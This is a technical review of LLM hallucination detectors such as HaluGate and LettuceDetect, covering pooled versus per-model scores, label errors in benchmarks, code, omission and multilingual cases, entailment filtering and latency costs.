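### Pooled scores and scores for each generator

The AUROC of 0.924 comes from a pool of answers by six generators. Rathmayr and colleagues also report results for each generator:

| Generator | Answers with a hallucination | LettuceDetect-large | Probe | Blend |
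|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Average of the six | 34.9% | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| All answers pooled | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.924 |

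All three detectors score higher on the pooled answers than they do on average within a single generator. Pooling can raise a detector's score because hallucination rates differ between models and tasks. A detector that scored answers only by which model wrote them, with Mistral 7B highest and GPT-4 lowest, would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each generator, because all the answers would tie. On the pooled answers it would reach 0.72, calculated from the hallucination rates in the table, because hallucinated answers are more likely than others to come from weaker models. Ranking the pooled answers only by task would give 0.73. A real detector can gain some of this advantage by recognizing a weak model's style or the type of task.

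Pooled scores are reasonable for ranking mixed traffic from several models for human review, but too optimistic for an operator who runs one model and wants to separate its good answers from its bad ones. They also make comparisons between papers unreliable. LUMINA, a detector that uses the generator's hidden states, has a published AUROC of 0.857 from separate tests on GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The blend averages 0.865 over the same two generators, which is too close to LUMINA's score to show which detector is better, but its pooled score of 0.924 makes it look far better.

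The differences between generators are uncertain. Only 42 of GPT-4's 450 answers contain a hallucination, and the 95% confidence interval for the blend on GPT-4 runs from 0.807 to 0.930. But LettuceDetect-large does worst on the two OpenAI models, which hallucinate least. If this pattern holds more widely, detectors will be least accurate on the models that most operators would want to use.

A fixed threshold makes the problem worse. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe's F1 is 0.763 on the pool but about 0.40 on each of the two OpenAI models, and the blend's F1 drops from 0.820 to between 0.56 and 0.58. Part of this drop would occur even if the detector recognized every generator's errors equally well, because F1 falls when hallucinations are rarer. A detector with 78% recall and 90% specificity, roughly LettuceDetect-large's results on the pool, would have an F1 of 0.84 at Mistral 7B's hallucination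 rate and 0.57 at GPT-4's lower rate, where more than half of its flags would be false.

### Answers from newer models

Rathmayr and colleagues tested whether the probe works on an unfamiliar generator by removing each of the six generators from the training data in turn. The effect on AUROC was close to zero on average and no more than about 0.02 in either direction for most generators. This is encouraging, but all six generators date from 2023, so the test doesn't measure how well the probe detects a current model's mistakes.

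*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) raised the same concern about older test sets. It counted RAGTruth among the benchmarks that addressed the problem because it includes responses from GPT-4, but little more than a year later, RAGTruth has the same weakness.

The available tests on newer material are discouraging but flawed. In *Hallucination Detection Comparison*, Blue Guardrails, a company that sells a hallucination detector, tested seven tools on answers to pharmaceutical questions. Between 24% and 65% of the answers contained a hallucination, depending on the model. Six rival tools, including Google Cloud's grounding check, classified 54% to 62% of answers correctly, while the company's own tool classified 94% correctly. The 94% deserves little weight because the company built both the benchmark and the tool. The rivals' low scores are more interesting,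 though the benchmark may apply a stricter standard of support than the one those tools were designed for.

Kovács and colleagues built their test set with models from 2026, but its errors are deliberate edits. LettuceDetect-large's low span F1 on code therefore shows that it fails on an unfamiliar kind of text. The score does not show that it misses the errors new models make naturally.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a human-labeled benchmark with very long contexts. Existing detectors fell well short of a perfect score on this and similar benchmarks. A basic LLM judge was competitive with more specialized methods.

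None of these tests measures how accurately HaluGate or LettuceDetect detects natural errors from current models. An operator who needs to know this will probably have to label a few hundred answers from their own service.

### Errors in the labels

All of these scores treat the human labels as correct. Niu and colleagues report that two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers in RAGTruth. If the annotators made mistakes independently and equally often, each would have been wrong about 4% of the time. But errors that both annotators overlooked don't lower the agreement rate, and there seem to be many of these.

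RAGTruth++, also by Blue Guardrails, is a new set of labels for 408 of the test answers. Two annotators reviewed each answer independently. According to Yu and colleagues, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues then relabeled the wider test set of 2,675 answers. An LLM judged every answer, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 where its judgment differed from the original labels. They marked at least one hallucinated span in 676 answers that previously had none marked, about 39% of the answers that RAGTruth counts as clean.

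Some of the new spans are clear errors that the first annotators missed. One article describes an illness that affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew members, and the summary says "100 passengers and 5 crew." Others are more debatable, such as a summary that calls Turkey a "common route" when the article calls it the easiest place from which to enter Syria. Generalizations like this one are the largest group, making up 39% of the new spans. The relabeling therefore corrected mistakes and applied a stricter standard, and it isn't clear how much each contributed.

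The new labels change LettuceDetect's results a lot:

| Labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RAGTruth (LettuceDetect-large) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Yu and colleagues' relabeled test set | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

On the relabeled test set, LettuceDetect's precision rises because some answers it was wrongly penalized for flagging are now marked as hallucinated. Its recall falls because it misses many of the newly marked errors, which is unsurprising because its training labels omit such errors. About 59% of the answers in the relabeled set count as hallucinated, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.74, higher than LettuceDetect's 0.68.

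The same problem affects the comparison between small detectors and large models. On the original labels, Dong and colleagues report a span F1 of 43% for GPT-5, while Kovács and Recski report 59% for their own LettuceDetect-large. GPT-5 found 71% of the marked text, but only 31% of what it flagged was marked. If annotators left out many real errors, some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms are correct. A detector trained on RAGTruth has an advantage because it has learned what RAGTruth's annotators tend to mark and ignore.

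gpt-6-sol's precision of 64% on RAGTruth has this weakness too. It flagged 499 supposedly clean answers, but Yu and colleagues found errors in 676 such answers, so its true precision could be much higher. Finding out would require checking how many of the 499 are among the 676.

The new labels may also be biased, but in the other direction. The two reviewers helped write a paper that presents an LLM-based detector, and that detector scored best on their labels. They reviewed only answers where an LLM disagreed with the original annotators, so errors that both missed remain in the labels. They checked 70 of the remaining 1,129 answers and found the labels over 98% accurate, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be as high as 8%.

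Labels produced by software or stronger models instead of human annotators can also be wrong. Kovács and colleagues' software recorded exactly which characters it had changed, yet a review of about 2,000 code examples still tightened 235 span boundaries and removed 23 invalid spans. Min and colleagues combined the marks of GPT-5 and o3 into reference labels for math solutions. On one set of competition problems, GPT-5 scored a token F1 of only 87% against these labels and o3 only 82%, even though the labels included their own marks. A difference of a few points between two detectors can easily be smaller than the uncertainty in the labels.

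## What each method catches and misses

An average score such as F1 doesn't show which errors a detector finds. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that a test with only two labels, hallucinated or not, gives a contradiction, an unsupported addition and an invalid inference the same label. The eight cases below separate such errors. All are invented except the nonexistent function, which is an example from Kovács and colleagues.

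| Case | Request | Grounding context | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse biography | Write a poem about Gustave Eiffel's life | A biography that gives his birth year as 1832 | A poem in which he is born in 1842 |
| Invented method | Debug a script that should run on the second graphics card | The script and the library's documentation | Correct code, except for a call to `set_active_device`, which doesn't exist |
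| No context | When was the Eiffel Tower built? | None | 1950 |
| Wrong document | When was the Eiffel Tower built? | A record that wrongly gives 1950 | 1950 |
| True addition | When was the Eiffel Tower built? | A record that gives 1887-1889 | 1887-1889, for the 1889 World's Fair |
| Omission | Summarize this medicine leaflet | "Take one tablet a day. Never take with alcohol." | Take one tablet a day |
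| Faulty inference | How long did the Eiffel Tower take to build? | A record that gives 1887-1889 | Work ran from 1887 to 1889, so it took five years |
| German request | Wann wurde der Eiffelturm gebaut? | A record that gives 1887-1889 | Der Eiffelturm wurde 1950 gebaut |

The gate's verdicts below are predictions based on HaluGate Sentinel's training labels and published examples, not measurements.

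### Creative and coding requests

Sentinel would probably classify the request for the verse biography as needing no fact-check because it contains the word "poem". It gives "Write a poem about spring" that label with near certainty, and a request for a poem about a real engineer is worded in much the same way. HaluGate would then skip the detector, and the wrong birth year would reach the user.

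A token-level detector could catch the year, since the biography gives a different one. But it would probably also flag much of the poetic invention, such as a second verse in which the young Eiffel dreams of iron, because the biography doesn't support that either. vLLM cites false alarms on poems as a reason to have a gate. We can only guess how many there would be, because the main benchmarks test prose answers, not verse. A reasonable compromise would be to run the detector on poems about real people but show only the flags on names, dates and numbers.

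The debugging request would probably skip the check too. vLLM lists "Debug this Python code" as an example of a prompt that needs no fact-check. In an example from LLM Semantic Router, Sentinel gives the same label to a request to implement binary search in Python, with 97% confidence. This is deliberate, as Liu, Chen and colleagues name code generation among the tasks that don't require factual verification. They report that Sentinel classifies 40-60% of queries as non-factual in practice.

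Code contains many factual claims, such as that a library has a function called `set_active_device`. That claim is easier to check than one about the height of the Eiffel Tower.

### How often models invent names in code

Programmers share reusable code in *packages*, which others install by name from a public registry. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and looked up the packages they named in the live Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were of packages that didn't exist when the model wrote the code. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all responses contained at least one such mention. For Python questions alone, the range was 3.9% to 5.9%.

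On the same questions, the commercial models of 2024 invented an average of 5.2% of the names they mentioned, and the open models 21.7%, so the open models have improved far more. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than the five that Churilov tested and may well invent fewer names.

An invented package name is also a security risk. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one and publish malware under it. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware.

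At these rates, a coding assistant that answered 100,000 such Python questions a day would name a nonexistent package in roughly 4,000 to 6,000 answers. If its gate skipped coding requests, the detector would check none of those answers.

Models also invent functions and arguments inside real libraries, like the method in the debugging case. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) found nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses. These figures are a poor guide to current rates because the models were older or small (GPT-4 and Claude 3 were among the strongest), all the tasks required libraries, and the count includes some misuse of data types.

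Ordinary software can catch many invented names without a hallucination detector. A registry lookup shows whether a package exists. *Static analysis* tools, which examine code without running it, can similarly check whether functions exist. The tools that Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested caught 14% to 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and the test set. They estimated from a manual review of errors that even an ideal static tool could catch only 48.5% to 77%.

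Lookups make mistakes too. A Python module can have a different name from the package that contains it, and an earlier version of Churilov's study counted some correct import statements as hallucinations for this reason. A lookup also fails to catch an invented name once an attacker has registered it, because the package then exists.

### The July 2026 benchmark

A lookup can't catch a real function used in the wrong place. To catch that error, a detector has to compare the code with the request and the surrounding files. The best evidence on how well detectors do this comes from the benchmark that Kovács and colleagues published in July 2026.

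Its 74,285 new examples include 18,524 about code and 11,365 about output from developer tools, such as test failures and search results. The rest use research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia. The code examples start from real bug fixes in open-source projects, which serve as the correct answers. Half contain small inserted errors with exact labels. The code in the test set comes from 12 projects that don't appear in the training data.

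Kovács and colleagues reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set and kept 2,015. A model flagged doubtful cases, and the researchers made the final decisions. They upheld 41 of 44 disputed errors and dropped the other three, which matched the original code. This review was more careful than that of most synthetic benchmarks, though no independent annotators labeled the set.

These are the results on the code examples:

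| Detector | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 | Response-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b as a judge | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra as a judge | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base, an encoder trained on the benchmark | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, a generative model trained on the benchmark | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

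The two judges have 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, and both had prompts adapted to code. They found at least half of the wrong text, but about 87% of the text they flagged was actually correct. Most of these false alarms were on new code, which the judges treated as unsupported because it wasn't in the supplied files. A bug fix nearly always contains new code, so the judges should have checked whether that code followed from the request.

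According to the model card for *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, four detectors that judge only whole answers scored between 50% and 54% on the average of recall and specificity, where guessing gets 50%. One of the four, MiniCheck-7B, flagged every answer.

These results are the best argument for a gate that skips code. If HaluGate Detector does as badly on code as LettuceDetect-large, nearly nine-tenths of the text it flags will be correct, and using it on coding requests would mostly annoy programmers with false alarms. Operators who want to check code should probably start with registry lookups and static analysis, then add a detector trained on code.

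The small trained detector also did better than gpt-oss-120b on tool output, with a span F1 of 0.72 against 0.33. The remaining errors were typically fluent answers with one miscopied version number, count or filename.

The benchmark provides less information about which types of error the detectors miss. Of the code examples with errors, 4,719 contain contradictions (such as a wrong value or condition), 2,275 contain invented names, and 2,274 contain behavior that nobody asked for. Kovács and colleagues don't report accuracy for each type. They report that LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B's span F1 on the full test set falls from 0.69 to 0.59 if a span counts only when its category is also right, which implies that about 85% of the correctly marked text had the right category.

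The error analysis suggests that the hardest code errors to catch come from misreading the request. Code with the wrong field name or condition may still use real names from the project and look valid. An invented method should be easier to catch, as long as the context includes the library's real functions.

### Do injected errors resemble natural ones?

Every error in the new examples is artificial, and models may make different mistakes when they aren't instructed to make them. There is good evidence that artificial errors are often easier to detect. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, where a model was instructed to hallucinate, but only 66-69% on benchmarks of natural errors.

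*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) found an even larger gap for errors in long image captions, though captions are very different from code. Gemini 3 Pro's token F1 was 0.64 on injected errors and 0.10 on real ones, while GPT-5.4's was 0.45 and 0.07. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on both kinds of error, so a synthetic test may still rank detectors correctly even when its scores are far too high.

*HalluPeer* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its best detector, trained only on errors injected into peer reviews of research papers, found all 20 genuine errors that annotators had identified in 1,161 real reviews. But its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate is per review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and only around 7% of its flags were correct. Because the test included only 20 genuine errors, the detector's true recall could also be as low as 83%.

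LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B also does worse on RAGTruth's natural errors than on edited documents, so it would probably score below 0.60 on natural errors in code. Part of its lead over LettuceDetect-large comes from training on the same kind of edits that the test uses. The judges' false alarms fall on correct code that human programmers wrote. That result doesn't depend on what the errors look like, so it should carry over to real use better than the other results.

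One easy way to test a detector on natural errors would be to collect answers from current coding assistants, use package registries and library documentation to find names that don't exist, and measure how many of them the detector marks. This would cover only one type of error, invented names, but the labels would be mostly reliable.

### Missing or wrong evidence

When no tool supplies a record, HaluGate can only label the answer as unverified. A better detector wouldn't help, because the text "1950" contains no sign that it is wrong. A large judge model may have learned the right date in training, but its verdict would then be only as reliable as what it learned. It is better to retrieve a document and then run the check.

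If the record wrongly gives 1950, even a perfect detector will pass an answer that repeats the error. HaluGate's design assumes the evidence is right. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe tool results as "high-quality ground truth", which is usually fair for a database query but less so for a web search.

Retrieving the wrong document has the same effect as retrieving a false one. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested software agents that extract values from datasheets for electronic parts, and some runs included a decoy datasheet. In six of eight silent failures, the agent accurately read the decoy. In one of these, Claude copied a row about a motor driver word for word to support a claim about another component's operating temperature.

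A simple check caught all six by searching the intended datasheet for the text the agent had quoted and finding no match. It also flagged five runs in which the agent had declined to answer. The check works only when the software is told which document is the right one, and an ordinary detector doesn't have that information.

From the user's point of view, the true addition causes a false alarm. The tower was built for the 1889 World's Fair, but the fair isn't in the record. A detector trained on RAGTruth will probably flag the phrase, because RAGTruth's annotators marked such details. Other benchmarks have looser criteria. FaithBench, one of those that Belikova and Rykov review, has a separate category for benign hallucinations and counts an addition as unwanted only if it is both unsupported and false.

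A detector can't apply that more lenient rule from the record alone, because the record doesn't show whether the addition is true. So the operator has to choose between flagging every addition and supplying more documents. Flagging every addition makes sense for a medical or legal service, where users need to trace each statement to a source, but it would be tiresome in a travel guide.

### Omissions

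The summary of the medicine leaflet is dangerous because it omits the warning about alcohol, but the leaflet supports every word of it. A token-level detector scores only the words in the answer, so it can't flag the omission. HaluGate probably wouldn't even run the detector, since Sentinel's training data puts summarization requests in the "not needed" class.

LLM judges are surprisingly bad at detecting omissions, although they could in principle report them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the transcript of a consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error and measured how often a judge gave the note with the error the lower score. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it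 was an omission, where chance would give 0.50.

Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in AI-written clinical notes.

Listing the facts in the transcript first, then checking whether the note contained each one, helped the judge detect omissions. Rewording the judge's prompt or taking a vote among several judgments made little difference. Checking each fact replaces a vague question about what is missing with a series of specific questions. A single prompt using this procedure caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. A pipeline of separate steps caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both still missed most omissions, especially when another part of the note repeated the missing fact.

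An operator could try something similar by running a token-level detector in reverse, with the summary as the evidence and the leaflet as the text to check. The detector would mark the parts of the leaflet that the summary doesn't cover. But a summary leaves out most of its source, so the detector would mark most of the leaflet.

Deciding which omissions matter is the hard part. When two frontier models graded the importance of the same clinical details without guidance, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, agreement was 0.66, but that figure comes from a different pair of models and a larger set of details.

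### Faulty inferences

In the faulty inference, both dates match the record and only the conclusion is wrong. Neither "five years" nor the correct answer, "about two years", appears in the record, so a detector that only matches words would flag both or neither. To tell them apart, a detector has to subtract one date from the other.

Published scores give little evidence of how often detectors catch bad reasoning. RAGTruth has labels for conflicts and baseless additions but not for reasoning errors. Belikova and Rykov list several benchmarks that include them, such as FELM and DiaHalu, but neither HaluGate nor LettuceDetect has published results on those benchmarks. A small encoder would probably be unreliable at detecting these errors.

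Better models could still solve this problem, because the premises and the conclusion are both in the input. TokenHD, the detector for mathematics, shows that even a model with 0.6 billion parameters can learn to find many reasoning errors in one subject. General detectors that write out their reasoning before marking spans, as SOPO does, also seem well suited to finding such errors.

### Other languages

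Sentinel might well classify the German question correctly, since the question is short and resembles its English equivalent, but Sentinel's English-only training makes this uncertain. HaluGate Detector has a similar weakness because its encoder, ModernBERT, was trained mostly on English text.

The model card for *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, a detector trained on multiple languages, reports a span F1 of 0.79 in English, 0.59 in German and 0.51 in Basque on PsiloQA, a test set in 14 languages. Most languages have only 100 test examples, which makes small differences between their scores unreliable.

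Response-level F1 is much higher, at 0.89 or above in every language, but it probably makes the detector look better than it is. PsiloQA withheld the documents that models needed to answer the questions, which makes hallucinations common and raises F1. The detector would probably still catch a date as plainly wrong as 1950 in any of these languages, but finding the exact hallucinated words in a longer German answer would be harder.

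### What a better model could fix

A better gate could classify the poem, the debugging request and the German question correctly, because each prompt shows that the answer will make factual claims. The developers could achieve much of this improvement by changing the training labels for code, summaries and mixed requests, without using a larger model.

The gate would still miss factual claims that nothing in the prompt predicts. If a user asks for a poem about autumn and the model adds a made-up statistic about falling leaves, only a classifier that reads the response could detect that it contains a factual claim.

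A better detector could catch more code errors, faulty inferences and errors in other languages. The other cases require different inputs or outputs, so a higher F1 on a benchmark like RAGTruth wouldn't resolve them. With no context or a wrong document, the detector needs another source. To confirm a true addition, it needs a source that covers the added fact. In the omission case, the detector already receives the missing warning in the leaflet, but it can only mark words in the summary.

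| Case | HaluGate's gate | Token-level detector, if it runs | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse biography | Probably skips the check | Probably catches the year, but also flags poetic invention | A gate trained on mixed requests, and a filter on flags |
| Invented method | Probably skips the check | Mostly false alarms from LettuceDetect-large; a detector trained on code often catches it | Name lookups, new training labels and a detector trained on code |
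| No context | Correctly asks for a check | Can't run | Retrieving a document |
| Wrong document | Correctly asks for a check | Passes the error | A second source, or knowing which document is right |
| True addition | Correctly asks for a check | Flags a true statement | More documents, or a policy that tolerates additions |
| Omission | Probably skips the check | Has nothing to flag | A separate check that lists the source's important facts |
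| Faulty inference | Correctly asks for a check | Uncertain | A detector that reasons better |
| German request | Unreliable | Uncertain for HaluGate; a multilingual detector probably catches it | Multilingual training for both models |

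## Running the two together, with an entailment check on flagged spans

HaluGate runs the gate and the detector in sequence and adds a third model, an entailment check that reviews each span the detector flags. An error gets a warning only if it makes it through all three stages, so the pipeline catches fewer errors than any single stage.

### One request through HaluGate

When a model uses a tool, the conversation usually passes through the router twice. The application first sends "When was the Eiffel Tower built?", and the model replies with a look-up request. The application runs the look-up and sends the conversation back with the record attached, and the model writes its answer. HaluGate can check the answer only on this second pass, when it has the question, the record and the answer.

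Before the model answers, the gate scores the user's question on whether it needs a fact-check. In vLLM's example, the score is 0.87, above the threshold of 0.6. The router copies the record from the conversation, which takes about a millisecond, and stores it with the question and the gate's decision until the answer arrives.

The detector then reads the record, the question and the finished answer, and returns "1950" and "500 meters". The entailment check compares each span with the record and labels both as contradictions. The router attaches the results to the response as HTTP headers, named fields that software can read but users don't normally see. The headers list the two spans, a count of two contradictions and a maximum severity of 4.

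Many requests skip most of these steps:

| Gate's decision | Grounding context | What HaluGate does | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not factual | Present or absent | Passes the answer on unchecked | About 12 ms |
| Factual | Absent | Labels the answer as unverified | About 12 ms |
| Factual | Present | Runs the detector and the entailment check | 76 to 162 ms |

If a service's models rarely call tools, most factual answers will carry the "unverified" label, and users will probably learn to ignore it.

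The second and third paths also depend on what the router accepts as context. In vLLM's post, context comes from tool messages, while Liu, Chen and colleagues also include context that the user supplies. If the router accepts only tool messages, a question about a pasted contract would get the "unverified" label even though the contract is in the prompt. This case is worth testing before relying on the pipeline.

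The 76 milliseconds is the sum of the steps' median times, and the 162 is the sum of their 99th percentiles. Since the steps are unlikely to all be at their slowest on the same request, the true 99th percentile is probably lower. But both sums seem to include only one flagged span. The entailment check takes about 18 milliseconds per span, so the Eiffel Tower answer, with two spans, would take about 94.

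### Headers, warnings, blocks and logs

Detection is off by default. An operator turns it on for particular kinds of request and chooses one of four actions, for which vLLM Semantic Router's documentation suggests these uses:

| Action | What happens to a flagged answer | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Header | It goes through with warning headers | Development and monitoring |
| Body | It goes through with a warning in the text | Warnings for users |
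| Block | The user gets an error instead | High-stakes services |
| None | It goes through unchanged, and the router logs the result | Silent monitoring |

For unverified answers, the operator can choose any of these except blocking.

vLLM's post calls the header `x-vsr-hallucination-detected`, but the documentation calls it `X-Hallucination-Detected`. An application that checks for the wrong name will miss every hallucination warning. A newer vLLM Semantic Router page also gives different values for the settings, such as "annotate" and "warn", so operators should check the names against the version they run.

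Blocking flagged answers is hard to justify at current accuracy, because LettuceDetect-large flags about 10% of the clean answers in RAGTruth. An application could instead block only answers with a severity of 4, which means a contradiction. That would spare many good answers but let through most invented details, because these usually add to the source instead of contradicting it.

Another problem is that the detector needs the finished text, but chat services often display an answer while the model is still writing it. To block an answer or put a warning at the top, the router has to hold the answer back until the model finishes, which takes 5 to 30 seconds by vLLM's estimate. *LettucePrevent*, a system that checks words during generation, avoids this wait but is less accurate. Its own small detector had an F1 of 0.39 on partial answers, and LettuceDetect-base had 0.36.

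vLLM Semantic Router's *TruthLens* (2025), a design proposal, goes beyond warnings. In one mode, the router sends the flagged spans back to the generator with the context and asks for a corrected answer, up to three times. The proposal estimates that this removes 40-60% of hallucinations, but it doesn't report a test on the router. The loop can also end with an error still in place, since it stops once the detector's score is low enough, and a rewritten error may simply be one that the detector misses.

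TruthLens also offers a formula for the score above which the router should act:

τ = 1 / (1 + λ(1 − π)/π)

Here λ is how many times worse a missed hallucination is than a false alarm, and π is the share of responses that contain a hallucination. If λ is 10 and π is 5%, the threshold is 0.005, which would flag almost everything. The formula also lowers the threshold when hallucinations are rarer, which is backwards. For a calibrated score, the right threshold is 1/(1 + λ), or 0.09 here. It doesn't depend on π because a calibrated score already reflects how common hallucinations are. For medical services, the proposal puts λ at 10 to 100 and recommends a threshold of 0.3 to 0.5, which matches neither formula.

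### What the entailment check does

HaluGate's entailment check uses the grounding context as evidence (the *premise*) to test a flagged span (the *hypothesis*). The model for this check, HaluGate Explainer, is another ModernBERT-base.

| Label | Meaning | Severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The context conflicts with the span | 4 | Flag as an error |
| Neutral | The context doesn't settle it | 2 | Flag as unverifiable |
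| Entailment | The context supports the span | 0 | Drop as a false alarm |

The check therefore both explains and filters flags. The name "severity" is misleading because the score doesn't measure how much harm an error could do. An invented drug dose scores 2 if the leaflet gives no dose, while a wrong year in a travel guide scores 4.

This step replaced vLLM's five-label token classifier, which had an F1 of 21.7%. Comparing that score with the two-label detector's 59% is somewhat unfair, because the five-label model had to name each error's type as well as find it.

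Later work supports a separate typing step, at least for small encoders. KR Labs' *lettucedect-v2-taxonomy-head*, from the group behind LettuceDetect, reports results for a classifier that assigns types to spans found by another encoder. The encoder's span F1 falls from 0.64 to 0.46 when a span counts only if its type is also right, which implies that about 72% of the correctly marked text got the right type. The types differ from HaluGate's labels, so the result doesn't directly measure HaluGate's check.

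But one model can do both jobs. LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, a generative model from Kovács and colleagues, outputs spans and their types together and scores 0.59 on the same measure. So vLLM's failed experiment is evidence against one token classifier, not against combining the two tasks. KR Labs reports that the router now supports the group's new models. An operator who uses the generative model no longer needs an entailment check to explain flags, but could still use one to filter them.

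### Is "1950" a fair hypothesis?

Entailment models learn mostly from pairs of full sentences. A record can contradict "The Eiffel Tower was built in 1950", but "1950" alone is not a claim, so its natural label is neutral. That label would give the clearest error in the example a severity of 2 instead of 4.

vLLM's illustration of the check avoids this problem by testing "built in 1950", although the detector in the same post returns only "1950". The premise is also tidier than the real one. It reads "The Eiffel Tower was built in 1887-1889", whereas the tool returned a list of named fields.

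A bare fragment could also make the filter remove flags on real errors. Suppose the record also mentions a repair in 1950. Because the number now appears in the context, the entailment check might classify it as supported and remove the flag. The same could happen whenever a model copies a real value but attaches it to the wrong thing, such as giving the tower's full height as the height of its first floor.

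Using the whole sentence as the hypothesis can prevent the filter from removing false alarms. The Eiffel Tower answer is one sentence with two errors, so the record contradicts it as a whole. If the detector had wrongly flagged "Paris", the check would label that span a contradiction too.

| Hypothesis | Probable label for the wrong date | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "1950" | Neutral | Drops a real error if 1950 appears elsewhere in the context |
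| "The Eiffel Tower was built in 1950" | Contradiction | Software has to extract the claim correctly |
| The whole answer | Contradiction | Keeps false alarms that share a sentence with a real error |

These labels are predictions, but a developer could easily test them by running the three versions on spans from RAGTruth. The short, complete claim is probably the best hypothesis. Alternatively, KR Labs' typing model processes the full answer and context before averaging the span's token vectors, so its representation of "1950" can reflect that the number is a construction date.

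The sample configuration in TruthLens includes a "context window" of 50, so the router may now pass some surrounding text to the entailment check. It also sets a minimum span length of 2. If that setting counts words, it would discard a one-word span such as "1950" before the entailment check.

### A filter can't restore missed errors

According to vLLM's post, the detector provides recall and the entailment check provides precision. The claim about precision is plausible, but the claim about recall is odd because, according to the same post, the detector misses nearly half of hallucinations.

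Suppose a set of answers contains 100 errors. A detector that matches vLLM's description might catch 53 of them and raise 26 false flags, for a precision of 53/79, or 0.67. An entailment check then removes 80% of the false flags and 5% of the correct ones. Both rates are assumptions, because vLLM hasn't published them.

| | True flags | False flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
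| Detector alone | 53 | 26 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With the assumed filter | 50.35 | 5.2 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| With a perfect filter | 53 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Users would see far fewer false alarms. But the entailment check only runs on spans the detector has flagged, so it can't recover any of the 47 missed errors. Even a perfect check would leave recall at 0.53. *LettucePrevent* says of its own weak detector that "everything downstream inherits that ceiling".

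The two stages work better together if the operator also lowers the detector's threshold. Suppose this raises the number of errors caught from 53 to 70 and the number of false flags from 26 to 100. On its own, that detector would be too noisy to use, with a precision of 0.41. The same filter would leave 66.5 true flags and 20 false ones, which gives a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.71. This F1 is higher than even a perfect filter could reach at the original threshold.

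The TruthLens configuration follows this approach by lowering the detector's threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 and turning on filtering for spans whose entailment score reaches 0.75. How well this works in practice depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Both are ModernBERT encoders, so a loose paraphrase that confuses one may also confuse the other.

A second detector can raise recall only if it checks the whole answer and can add its own flags. The blend of LettuceDetect with a probe works this way, as does *SpanCalib-VLM*, which combines the flags of two detectors on answers about images.

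### What the gate saves

Liu, Chen and colleagues give the expected cost of HaluGate per request as

E = C_gate + p(C_det + k × C_nli)

where C_gate, C_det and C_nli are the costs of the gate, the detector and one entailment check, p is the share of requests that the gate sends on, and k is the average number of flagged spans. Without a gate, the cost would be C_det + k × C_nli for every request.

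vLLM's median times are 12 milliseconds for the gate, 46 for the detector including the extraction of context, and 18 for an entailment check. With one flagged span per answer (an assumption) and p = 0.65, the gated cost is

12 + 0.65 × (46 + 18) = 53.6 milliseconds

compared with 64 without the gate. The gate saves time as long as

p < 1 − C_gate / (C_det + k × C_nli)

which is 1 − 12/64, or 81%, in this case. If more than 81% of requests are factual, it is faster to check everything. Longer contexts favor the gate, because the detector slows down but the gate still reads only the question:

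| Context | With the gate | Without it | Saving | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short record | 54 ms | 64 ms | 16% | 81% |
| 4,000 tokens | 106 ms | 144 ms | 27% | 92% |
| 16,000 tokens | 262 ms | 384 ms | 32% | 97% |

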